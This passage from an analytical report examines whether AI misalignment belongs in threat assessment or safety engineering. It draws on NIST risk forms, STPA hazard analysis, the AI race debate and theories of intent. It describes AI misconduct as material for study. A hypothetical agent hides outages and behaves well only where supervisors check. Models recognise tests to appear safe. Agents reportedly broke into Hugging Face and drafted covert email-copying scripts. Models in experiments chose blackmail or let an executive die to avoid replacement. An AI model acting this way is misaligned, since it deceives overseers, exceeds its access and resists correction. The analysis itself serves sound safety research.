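The language of threats also influences what agencies do. When they face an adversary, they try to identify who is responsible, threaten retaliation and keep what they know secret. None of this fits a misaligned system well. An agency could lose time looking for a foreign sponsor who does not exist. Retaliation has no obvious target. Secrecy could make matters worse, because any other companies running the same model or training new ones in the same way would need to know about the flaw.

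Proponents of the threat-actor view do not have to adopt these remedies, and they mostly don't. The Federation of American Scientists emphasizes testing, access controls and monitoring, which would be useful against an unreliable machine as well as a disloyal one. Huang and colleagues retrained one Qwen model to correct the motives on which it had scored worst. Its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 percent, with little loss of general performance, and to 22 percent when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. Retraining alone helped more than improved monitoring alone, and nothing equivalent can be done to a foreign rival. Retraining requires access to the model's weights, so a security agency would usually need the developer's cooperation.

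## The view that misalignment is an engineering hazard

Developers can test an AI model, restrict its permissions and retrain it, as engineers would with any unreliable machine. Some engineers conclude that misalignment never belonged in threat assessment, because safety engineering already covers it. For decades, designers of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have asked how a machine could cause harm and what evidence would show that it won't, without needing to identify an adversary. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) places AI failures "firmly within the scope of traditional risk frameworks" for safety-critical technology. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about military uses of AI.

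### Safety and security in nuclear power, biology and industry

Engineers mostly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, and nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorized acts. The agency says there is no exact distinction between the two, but that security generally concerns intentional actions by people, while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause". On that wording, damage to a reactor by a misaligned AI system would fall under safety, because an AI system is not a person.

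Reactor designers and guards also plan for different events. Designers work from a design basis, the range of conditions and events that a plant must withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength. Guards work from a design basis threat, which describes the adversaries they must be able to stop, including their numbers, equipment and skills, whether an employee might help them, and whether they want to steal material or sabotage the plant. Geologists can estimate the earthquake's strength from past earthquakes, and intelligence agencies can assess likely attackers. A misaligned AI system would be difficult to describe in either a design basis or a design basis threat, because there are few past cases and its aims would be unknown.

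Both groups rely on "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, but the IAEA defines the term differently for safety and security. In safety, the layers should be independent, so that no single technical, human or organizational failure leads to harm. In security, they are obstacles that someone has to overcome or get around. Unlike a flood, a thief who gets past one barrier will look for a gap in the next, and a capable AI system might do the same.

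Biologists make a similar distinction. The World Health Organization uses "biosafety" for the practices that prevent accidental exposure to pathogens or their accidental release, and "biosecurity" for those that prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release. Pricking a finger with a contaminated needle is a biosafety problem, while taking a vial home to sell is a biosecurity problem. By analogy, an AI laboratory can be excellent at protecting model weights from thieves (biosecurity) but poor at preventing a model from doing harm in its own developer's hands (biosafety), or the reverse.

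In industry, the two disciplines have separate scales. Functional safety engineers assign a safety integrity level to a protective function, such as a valve that closes when pressure rises too high. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the four levels, which depend on how often the function fails when it is needed. The industrial cybersecurity standard IEC 62443 also has four levels, which depend on the kind of attacker.

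| Level | Safety: chance that the function fails when needed | Security: violation the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10% | Casual or accidental |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1% | Deliberate, with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% | Deliberate, with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01% | Deliberate, with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

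The security column repeats Singer's formula, with means, resources and skills as capability and motivation as intent. The safety column has no attacker but requires a failure rate that testers can measure.

Many languages have a single word for safety and security, including German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*) and Chinese (*anquan*). French has two, but nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for safety while aviation officials use it for security. Dabetić and Janjić, in *Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, complain that usage of the terms is overlapping and inconsistent in both Serbian and foreign writing. In an international agreement, "AI safety" could therefore mean protection from accidents to one signatory and protection from enemies to another.

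### Germanwings flight 9525

A measure that protects against attackers can increase other risks. After the September 11 attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock against hijackers. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. The captain tried to break down the door but failed. The aircraft crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately while suffering from a mental disorder that he had not disclosed to the airline.

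The door worked as intended, but its designers had assumed that danger would come from the cabin and that the airline could trust whoever was in the cockpit. European regulators responded by recommending that two authorized people stay in the cockpit at all times, though they relaxed this advice the following year. The co-pilot was an insider threat, so security officers could also claim the case for their field. The lesson for both fields is that a barrier against outsiders can keep out the person who needs to intervene.

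AI developers could face the same conflict. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that an AI system should check that a command comes from its real operator before obeying it. This protects the system from impostors. But a system that could interfere with the check could treat its real operator as an impostor and ignore an order to stop. Secrecy creates a similar problem, since a laboratory that excludes outsiders to prevent theft also excludes inspectors who might notice that a model is misaligned.

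### One misaligned agent on two NIST forms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a method that covers both attacks and accidents. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30, deals with federal information systems, and officials from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies helped to write it. Like the DHS lexicon, it defines a threat broadly, as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. It then sorts the sources of threats into four types:

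- adversarial sources, which are people, groups, organizations or states that seek to exploit an organization's dependence on computers
- accidental sources, which are people who make mistakes in their everyday work
- structural sources, which are failures of equipment, software or environmental controls
- environmental sources, which are disasters and outages beyond the organization's control.

Several of these can cause the same kind of event. A server may go offline because of an attack, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

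Analysts record adversaries on one form and accidental, structural and environmental sources on another. They score an adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how specifically it singles out an organization or its people). For the other sources they score only the range of effects, from almost none of the organization's computer resources to almost all. Each score runs from 0 to 100, in five bands from very low to very high.

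Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. During training, the agent was scored highly for reporting uninterrupted service, and it learned to leave outages out of its reports. When supervisors begin checking some of the servers themselves, the agent reports outages on those servers accurately but still omits outages on the rest. An analyst might fill in the forms as follows.

| Field | Adversarial form | Non-adversarial form |
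|---|---|---|
| Type of source | Privileged insider, the nearest match | Structural (software) |
| Capability | High | No such field |
| Intent | No suitable score | No such field |
| Targeting | Very low, as it did not choose the company | No such field |
| Range of effects | No such field | High, as it maintains most of the company's systems |

The intent field on the adversarial form does not fit the agent. Even at the bottom of NIST's scale, an adversary "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organization's resources, and the agent seeks none of these things. Its concealment makes scoring harder still, because adversaries in the two lowest bands do not care whether anyone detects them, while those in the high band are very concerned to avoid detection. An analyst would leave the field blank if they went by the agent's aim, but might enter a score above 80 if they went by its conduct,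 and readers would then assume that the company faced a hostile campaign.

The agent fits the non-adversarial form more easily, but the form omits what makes it dangerous. NIST attributes structural failures to aging, exhausted resources or conditions outside the expected range. The agent has not worn out, and it is operating under ordinary conditions and doing what its training rewarded. The form also has no place to record that the agent behaves differently where supervisors are looking. Suppose the agent omits 10 percent of outages and supervisors start checking half of the servers. An ordinary software fault would continue at the same rate, so they would find it in the half they checked and infer that it affected the rest. With this agent, they would find nothing and might conclude that someone had fixed the fault, while the agent continued to omit 10 percent of outages on the other servers.

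NIST calls this kind of change "threat shifting", but its guide defines the term only for adversaries that change their timing, target, resources or method to get around a safeguard.

This is a problem with the forms more than the method. An analyst who uses the standard forms has to classify an AI system as either an adversary or a malfunction. But NIST encourages organizations to adapt its categories and scales, so an agency could add a type of source for AI systems and score each one's capability, measured tendencies, response to safeguards and range of effects. NIST also does not prescribe a formula for combining the scores, so Cox's objection to multiplying them does not apply to the guide.

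### Accidents as failures of control

Some safety engineers use a method that does not require this choice. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats accidents as failures of control. People or machines try to keep a hazardous system within safe limits, and an accident happens when they fail. The cause may be a broken part, a mistaken operator, an attack, or an interaction between parts that all worked as intended.

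STAMP represents a system as a loop. A controller sends commands to a process through actuators and receives information about the state of the process through sensors. The controller has a process model, a representation of how the process works and what state it is in. If operators believe that a valve is closed when it is open, they may give a disastrous command that would have made sense if the valve were closed.

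Engineers apply this model through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

1. They identify the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control loops, including managers and regulators where these matter.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. For an order to shut down an AI system, these would be failing to give it when necessary, giving it when other services depend on the system, giving it too late, and lifting it too soon.
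4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to loss of control of AI. They examined a simple loop in which a human controls a process that contains an AI system. To help engineers with the fourth step, they compiled a table of possible causes, which fall into four groups.

| Part of the loop | How control could fail |
|---|---|
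| Operators' rules and decisions | Safety limits are missing or vague. Operators relax them after a period without accidents, react too slowly, or refuse to shut down a system they have come to depend on. |
| Operators' understanding of the AI | They misjudge its goals or abilities, trust good behavior that it shows only in tests, or miss a change in its surroundings. |
| The AI system | It pursues other goals, ranks its goals differently from what its designers intended, or refuses a command because obeying would be dangerous. |
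| Commands and feedback | Information or commands arrive late, incorrectly or not at all. |

Several of these causes would never appear in an assessment of hostile actors. Refusing to shut down a system that a business depends on is passive loss of control, and it also reflects the competitive pressures that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. An AI system that disobeys because it understands a danger better than its operator does has no harmful objective, but the operator has still lost control of it. The table also lists misalignment and deception as reasons an operator's understanding might be wrong, so an engineer can analyze a deceptive system without deciding whether deception requires a mind.

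To test the table, Barrett and colleagues imagined a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online conversations and flag possible bomb threats. They found the method easy to apply and many of the general causes relevant to the agency's system. They also cite an earlier analysis by Simon Mylius of an AI coding agent, in which STPA identified causes that less structured methods could miss.

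This is modest evidence. The intelligence agency was hypothetical, the people who applied the table had also written it, and they did not compare STPA with other methods. They left out systems with interacting AI agents, self-improving systems, and every stage of development before operation. They also say no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. STPA identifies causes but does not estimate how likely they are, so an official could not use it to decide whether loss of control deserves more money than a foreign rival.

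The method might not work for systems much more capable than people. Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers have applied STPA to large organizations, in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. They concede that an AI system could differ in its speed and the scale of its deception. They suggest that drawing the control loop could help designers discover that such a system would be uncontrollable before they build it, though it would not make the system controllable.

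### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning, a practice they call "safety revisionism". In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or critical assets in a particular use. In AI, they say, the word often means alignment with human goals or limits on a model's dangerous capabilities. They object that this directs attention to what a system is supposedly trying to do rather than to the hazards of relying on it. They cite reports that Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models perform poorly in Arabic. A mistranslation could lead to the wrong person's death even if the model had no objective of its own.

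Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then use a safety case to show that a system stays below that threshold. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Google DeepMind, they say, reverses the order by using a safety case to set a target. Other developers promise to show that a model will not "strategically undermine" their safety measures, without defining the phrase or giving an acceptable probability. They think this lets companies decide how many deaths are tolerable, a decision Starr thought belonged to democratic institutions.

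The criticism of thresholds is persuasive. Nobody would license a reactor on a promise that it will probably not melt down, and a developer who claims that loss of control is unlikely should likewise be able to say how unlikely and who agreed to that figure. The objection to studying a system's intent is weaker, because Khlaaf and Myers West themselves define safety as preventing harm from any source, including "the system intent itself". By that definition, a wrong objective is a hazard engineers should look for. They consider the evidence for such objectives speculative and reliant on hypothetical scenarios. Huang and colleagues have since measured related tendencies, though also in artificial settings.

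### Systems that recognize a test

A stronger reply from researchers who worry about misalignment is that failure rates mean little if a system behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Barrett and colleagues explain that traditional hazard analysis works best when failures come from broken parts and the system does not learn or adapt. They add that a system might hide its abilities during tests, leading its operators to prepare safeguards for a weaker system.

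The arithmetic of testing shows how misleading the results could be. To be 95 percent confident that a protective function fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the threshold for the highest safety integrity level, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. This is expensive but possible for a valve, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Now suppose an AI system fails in 2 percent of real cases but recognizes 99 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would observe failures in only

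0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or 0.02 percent of trials. They would assign the system to level 3 when it belongs in level 1. More trials would only make them more confident of the wrong number.

Safety engineers can answer that failure rates are only one of their tools. They could assume that the model will misbehave and require the systems around it to prevent serious harm, just as a reactor's containment building is meant to contain an accident whatever its cause. The safety case would then be about the containment, so engineers would not need to know the model's objectives.

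Even so, they would need to know whether the containment could withstand something that searches it for weaknesses, and testing this calls for a method from security. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now use the term for checking whether a model produces harmful outputs. The original exercise would test containment better if the red team acted as a misaligned model might.

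## The view that foreign rivals and misuse rightly come first

An official can believe that losing control of AI would be catastrophic and still spend most of a security budget on countering foreign rivals and criminals. Whether misalignment is classed as a threat or a hazard, agencies have to divide money and analysts between it and dangers that are already doing damage. Defenders of current priorities argue that hostile people are using AI now, that a country ahead in AI can better handle every other risk, and that agencies should work on what they are equipped to affect.

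### Dangers with a record

States and criminals have shown hostile intent and a willingness to use AI. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) describes a September report by Anthropic, which found that the Iranian government had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships, and that an operation linked to China had used them to look for potential spies among Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on allegations that he had hidden a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that the FBI warned in November that hackers were using an open-source AI tool to automate break-ins.

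Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The charge against the engineer is unproven, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who cited the case as a warning, did not say that a foreign state was behind it. But nobody doubts that states spy or that criminals break into computers. Loss of control in the strict, catastrophic sense has not happened, so an official who moved staff to it from espionage and computer crime would give up a fairly certain benefit for a speculative one.

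Events in 2026 partly weaken this argument. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. In Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening.

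These cases show that AI can do harm even when no one with bad intentions is using it, but not that severe loss of control has occurred. The July intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the email scripts did nothing. If officials ranked dangers only by the damage done so far, the agents would be on the list, well below hostile states. However, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, so the company's supervision cannot explain why the damage stayed limited.

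Some analysts who take the July incident seriously trace it to people and organizations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" for failures that are almost unavoidable in complicated, tightly connected systems. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, accepts in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that security leaders should be on alert, but "not for the reasons OpenAI suggests". On either reading, the incident is a reason to supervise developers more closely, and an agency that watches only for hostile people would have missed it.

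People who make this argument also tend to compare actual misuse with hypothetical loss of control. The worst kinds of misuse, such as a pandemic started with AI's help, are hypothetical too. A few years without a severe case are weak evidence of how likely one is. If the chance were 10 percent a year, three years would pass without one about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The record is a good guide to where counterintelligence officers should work this year, but governments should not rely on it to decide what to prepare for over the next decade.

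### Leadership as protection

The argument that a country is safer if it leads in AI has support well beyond the Trump administration. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, made this argument in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that legislators of both parties recognized that the United States must lead "to preserve national security", and called for strong export controls. That June, the opening statement at a House hearing warned that if the country failed to act, the Chinese Communist Party would "seize another critical technology" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

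Vice President JD Vance gave an earlier official version of this view at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He opened by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) lists his four priorities as keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias and using it to create jobs.

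When Vance discussed security, the dangers he named came from people. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favorable commentary, includes his caveat that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

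Vance mostly treated safety rules as a burden on a promising industry. Clayton went further and presented leading in AI as a way to reduce risk. President Trump put him in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. In a Wall Street Journal interview published the day before and quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*, Clayton said, "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries." He added that being first would make the government better able to address those risks.

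He repeated the point on CNBC on October 16, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical ability. "We need to stay ahead of them," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. He also said the United States had to "lead responsibly".

A lead in AI could reduce risk. The leading country would usually discover a dangerous ability first, and could fix weaknesses in its power grid or warn hospitals before a rival acquired the same ability. Other countries might adopt its technical standards. It could also delay a release for more testing, while a country that was behind might feel it did not have time to do so.

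### A lead when the danger is at home

These benefits are clearest when the danger is a rival's AI, the case Clayton emphasized, and less clear when a country could lose control of its own. Suppose two countries are each building a very capable system. Each has a 10 percent chance of severe loss of control if it rushes and a 4 percent chance if it first spends six months testing. If the two chances are independent, the results are as follows.

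| What the countries do | Chance that at least one loses control |
|---|---|
| Both rush | 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19% |
| One tests, the other rushes | 1 − (0.96 × 0.90) = 13.6% |
| Both test | 1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 7.8% |

The order in which they finish does not change these figures. A six-month lead lowers the risk only if the leader uses it for testing, and the risk falls further if the leader can get its rival to test too. A government that treats any delay as a danger will find it hard to use its lead for testing. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that on September 30 Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models because other countries would continue. A government that refuses a pause can still test carefully, but it gives up one of the main uses of a lead.

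The example leaves out what a rival might do with an AI system it controls, and that danger depends heavily on who is first. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the June 2025 hearing that there could be an existential crisis if "any nation" built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under current conditions. It would be worse if a hostile nation built it. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) said that such systems could be disastrous "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". A lead helps keep them out of the wrong hands, but they will have guardrails only if the leader builds them, which is why Beall recommended preparing for these systems as well as protecting and promoting American AI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he calls the competition with China only the first of two races.

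Trying to be first can also increase the danger from the rival it is meant to contain. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns that Chinese leaders might launch a limited attack on an American superintelligence project if they thought it would end their ability to deter the United States. The project would be hard to hide because it would use enormous amounts of computing power and employ researchers whose movements foreign intelligence services could track.

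American leadership in AI gave Hugging Face little help when it needed to defend itself in July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company could not use the most advanced models from OpenAI or Anthropic and turned to Chinese models instead. The most capable models may therefore protect other organizations only if their developers let defenders use them.

Defenders of the race argue that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful country. The table partly supports them, because one country's caution still leaves a 13.6 percent risk. The largest reduction requires both countries to test, and there are signs of interest in that. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Washington to support an international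 effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. It also notes that Chinese President Xi Jinping had recently warned of a "loss of control" over AI, though not everyone agrees on what he meant. Neither the request nor the warning is an agreement, and a government could reasonably want a lead in case none is reached.

### What agencies are equipped to affect

An intelligence officer can recruit a source in a foreign ministry, and the FBI can arrest a suspected spy, but neither can retrain an AI model. An agency should therefore consider both how large each danger is and how much its next dollar would reduce it. If a million dollars would cut the expected harm from espionage by 2 percent but the expected harm from loss of control by only 0.01 percent, countering espionage would be the better use of the money unless the expected harm from loss of control were more than 200 times as large.

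Clayton applies similar reasoning to the government as a whole. He told CNBC in September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, the Justice Department and other agencies could already deal with harms from AI. The conservative outlet Townhall (2026) adds that a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into incidents involving AI agents could hold the responsible people accountable, without letting them "blame an inanimate tool". This is a real advantage of looking for human actors, since a company should not escape liability by describing its product as a rogue.

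However, liability works best when the harm is limited and someone survives to claim compensation, so it would offer little protection against an irreversible loss of control. Clayton's own comparison with aviation suggests a different kind of law. He said that the United States had promoted both aviation and safety at the same time, and would do the same with AI. But an airliner needs a regulator's certificate before it can carry passengers, so the same model would require AI developers to show that a system is safe before they release it.

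An agency's abilities also depend on what governments have asked it to do. Intelligence agencies have little skill in detecting misaligned systems partly because nobody gave them the task. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt Cold War warning methods to loss of control, which suggests that the agencies can learn. The administration has also begun to expand its own role. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a risk study that will cover "model control and accountability", alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity. An agency can reasonably leave misalignment to another institution that has the expertise and authority to deal with it. If no such institution exists, the agency's lack of skill only explains why nobody is responsible for the problem.

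### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also give human actors priority, but not because they want the United States to win a race. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies that spread slowly through society and stayed under human control. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable. Their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is about where to intervene:

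greater capability → greater power → loss of control

People who fear superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to align its goals with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on preventing capable systems from gaining that power. Companies and governments decide what an AI system may access, and can limit its power with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutoffs. Many of these measures come from the same safety engineering that Khlaaf and Myers West defend.

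They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until more measurements resolved the question. The probability of nuclear war, in contrast, reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observation would not remove much of that uncertainty.

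Some proponents of this view doubt that a system that took instructions dangerously literally would ever receive much power. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. These proponents regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, for cyberwarfare or to undermine democracy, and about businesses that use it to widen inequality.

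This last concern sets Narayanan and Kapoor far apart from Clayton and Vance, because they worry about American companies too and fear the concentration of power at home as well as abroad. They also expect any technological lead to be short, estimating in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that adversaries can match the most advanced systems within months. They therefore favor resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, through measures such as stronger defenses for hospitals and power grids and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Clayton warns that people can misuse openly released models, while Narayanan and Kapoor often want powerful AI to be more widely available so that defenders can use it.

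"AI as Normal Technology" also sees no strong reason for countries to race at the expense of safety. It argues that a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself, and it compares civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. But the paper leaves out military AI, so the comparison offers little guidance to a defense ministry. The website of the same name explains that "normal" is not meant to make adapting to AI sound trivial.

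The July incident counts against their idea that a system must earn trust before it gains access to anything important, because nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face. A system that recognizes tests could also earn trust it does not deserve. But the incident supports their emphasis on resilience. Better security at Hugging Face would have helped whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent, and the company relied on an openly available model to defend itself. An agency that concentrates on human attackers would therefore also provide some protection against misaligned AI, though mainly for the systems the AI might attack. Russell says that the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where stronger defenses at other organizations would have made no difference.

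## Whether a misaligned AI has intent in the sense that threat assessment needs

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they divided up the work, shared what they found and kept looking for ways around obstacles, but OpenAI says they acted without malice. Both can be true because "intent" has more than one meaning. An analyst who has to give intent a single score needs to know which meaning the evidence supports and which the assessment requires.

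### Three meanings of intent

The most familiar meaning of intent is hostility. A terrorist who bombs a railway station wants people to die, and would consider the attack a failure if nobody did. People who deny that a machine can have intent usually mean hostility of this kind.

An actor can also cause harm in pursuit of a goal without wanting the harm. A burglar who smashes a window to steal jewelry would have preferred to find it open. The owner still has to pay for the glass, and if the window doesn't break, the burglar will try another.

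Intent can also mean a pattern of behavior that an observer predicts best by assuming a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will protect its queen by assuming it wants to win, and the prediction works whether or not the computer wants anything. The DHS definition requires a state of mind or a desire, so it is unclear whether it covers the chess computer, although it does cover the terrorist and the burglar.

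### A test of what an agent intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that fits the burglar and can also apply to software. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends them to grow. In simplified form, the condition is

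value of the chosen action ≤ value of another action with the outcome guaranteed

The definition separates an agent's aims from the side effects of its actions. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the insurance pays $50,000 and the garage is worth $30,000 to him. Burning it leaves him $20,000 better off, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, he would gain $50,000 by leaving the garage alone, so he would not burn it. He therefore intended to collect the insurance. If something else were certain to destroy Alice's car, he would still gain only by burning the garage, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Lawyers call this narrow sense direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and also includes the "almost certain side-effects" of what someone directly intends,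 such as the destruction of Alice's car.

Necessary steps toward a goal count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee has to obtain the beans, work the machine and resist being switched off before it finishes. By this definition it intends all three, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

Intent also depends on beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

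Observers can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral test. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behavior. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the researchers moved the coin.

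The test can give false results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioral test agrees with their definition of intent if a system always chooses the best available action and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Real models meet those conditions only roughly, so an analyst would need to run many variations of the test before trusting the result.

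### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiments on harmful choices by AI models come from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with harmless business instructions and access to company email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In another, it could leak confidential files to a competitor. In the most extreme scenario, the executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the alert that would save him.

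VentureBeat reports that leading models chose blackmail in 65 to 96 percent of runs when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Lynch as saying that a goal conflict alone, or a threat of replacement or reduced autonomy alone, was enough to produce harmful behavior. In the extreme scenario, most models would let the executive die. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

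LawAI, a legal research organization, argues in a commentary that the transcripts leave little doubt that the models acted with *mens rea*, the criminal-law term for a guilty mind. It applies the intentional stance to legal responsibility, arguing that the threat of replacement, and the incentives it creates for a system pursuing a goal, best explain what the models did. It does not claim that the models have "true" intentions or experiences.

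The percentages are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Lynch said he had tried hundreds of prompts to get blackmail from Claude, and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. This suggests that many models share the tendency, but also that the researchers searched hard for conditions that would bring it out. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic called the life-and-death scenario "extremely contrived" and did not expect anyone to set up current models that way.

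*Narration-of-Thought* (June 2026), a small replication, found much less harmful behavior. It used the blackmail and espionage scenarios to test a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning. Every model clearly refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or hedged, and many of the hedges were apparent refusals that ran out of space. Because the models made no harmful choices, the experiment could not show whether the method worked.

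Developers may have made their models safer since 2025, or the models may have learned to refuse scenarios widely discussed online. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. The 2025 rates therefore do not measure current intent, but the replication has not refuted them.

### Apes, actors and "scheming"

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, think the field has been too quick to see intent in such results. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted all the signs that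 another chimpanzee, Nim, made with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, who often repeated signs until he got food or a tickle. Funding for ape language research then collapsed.

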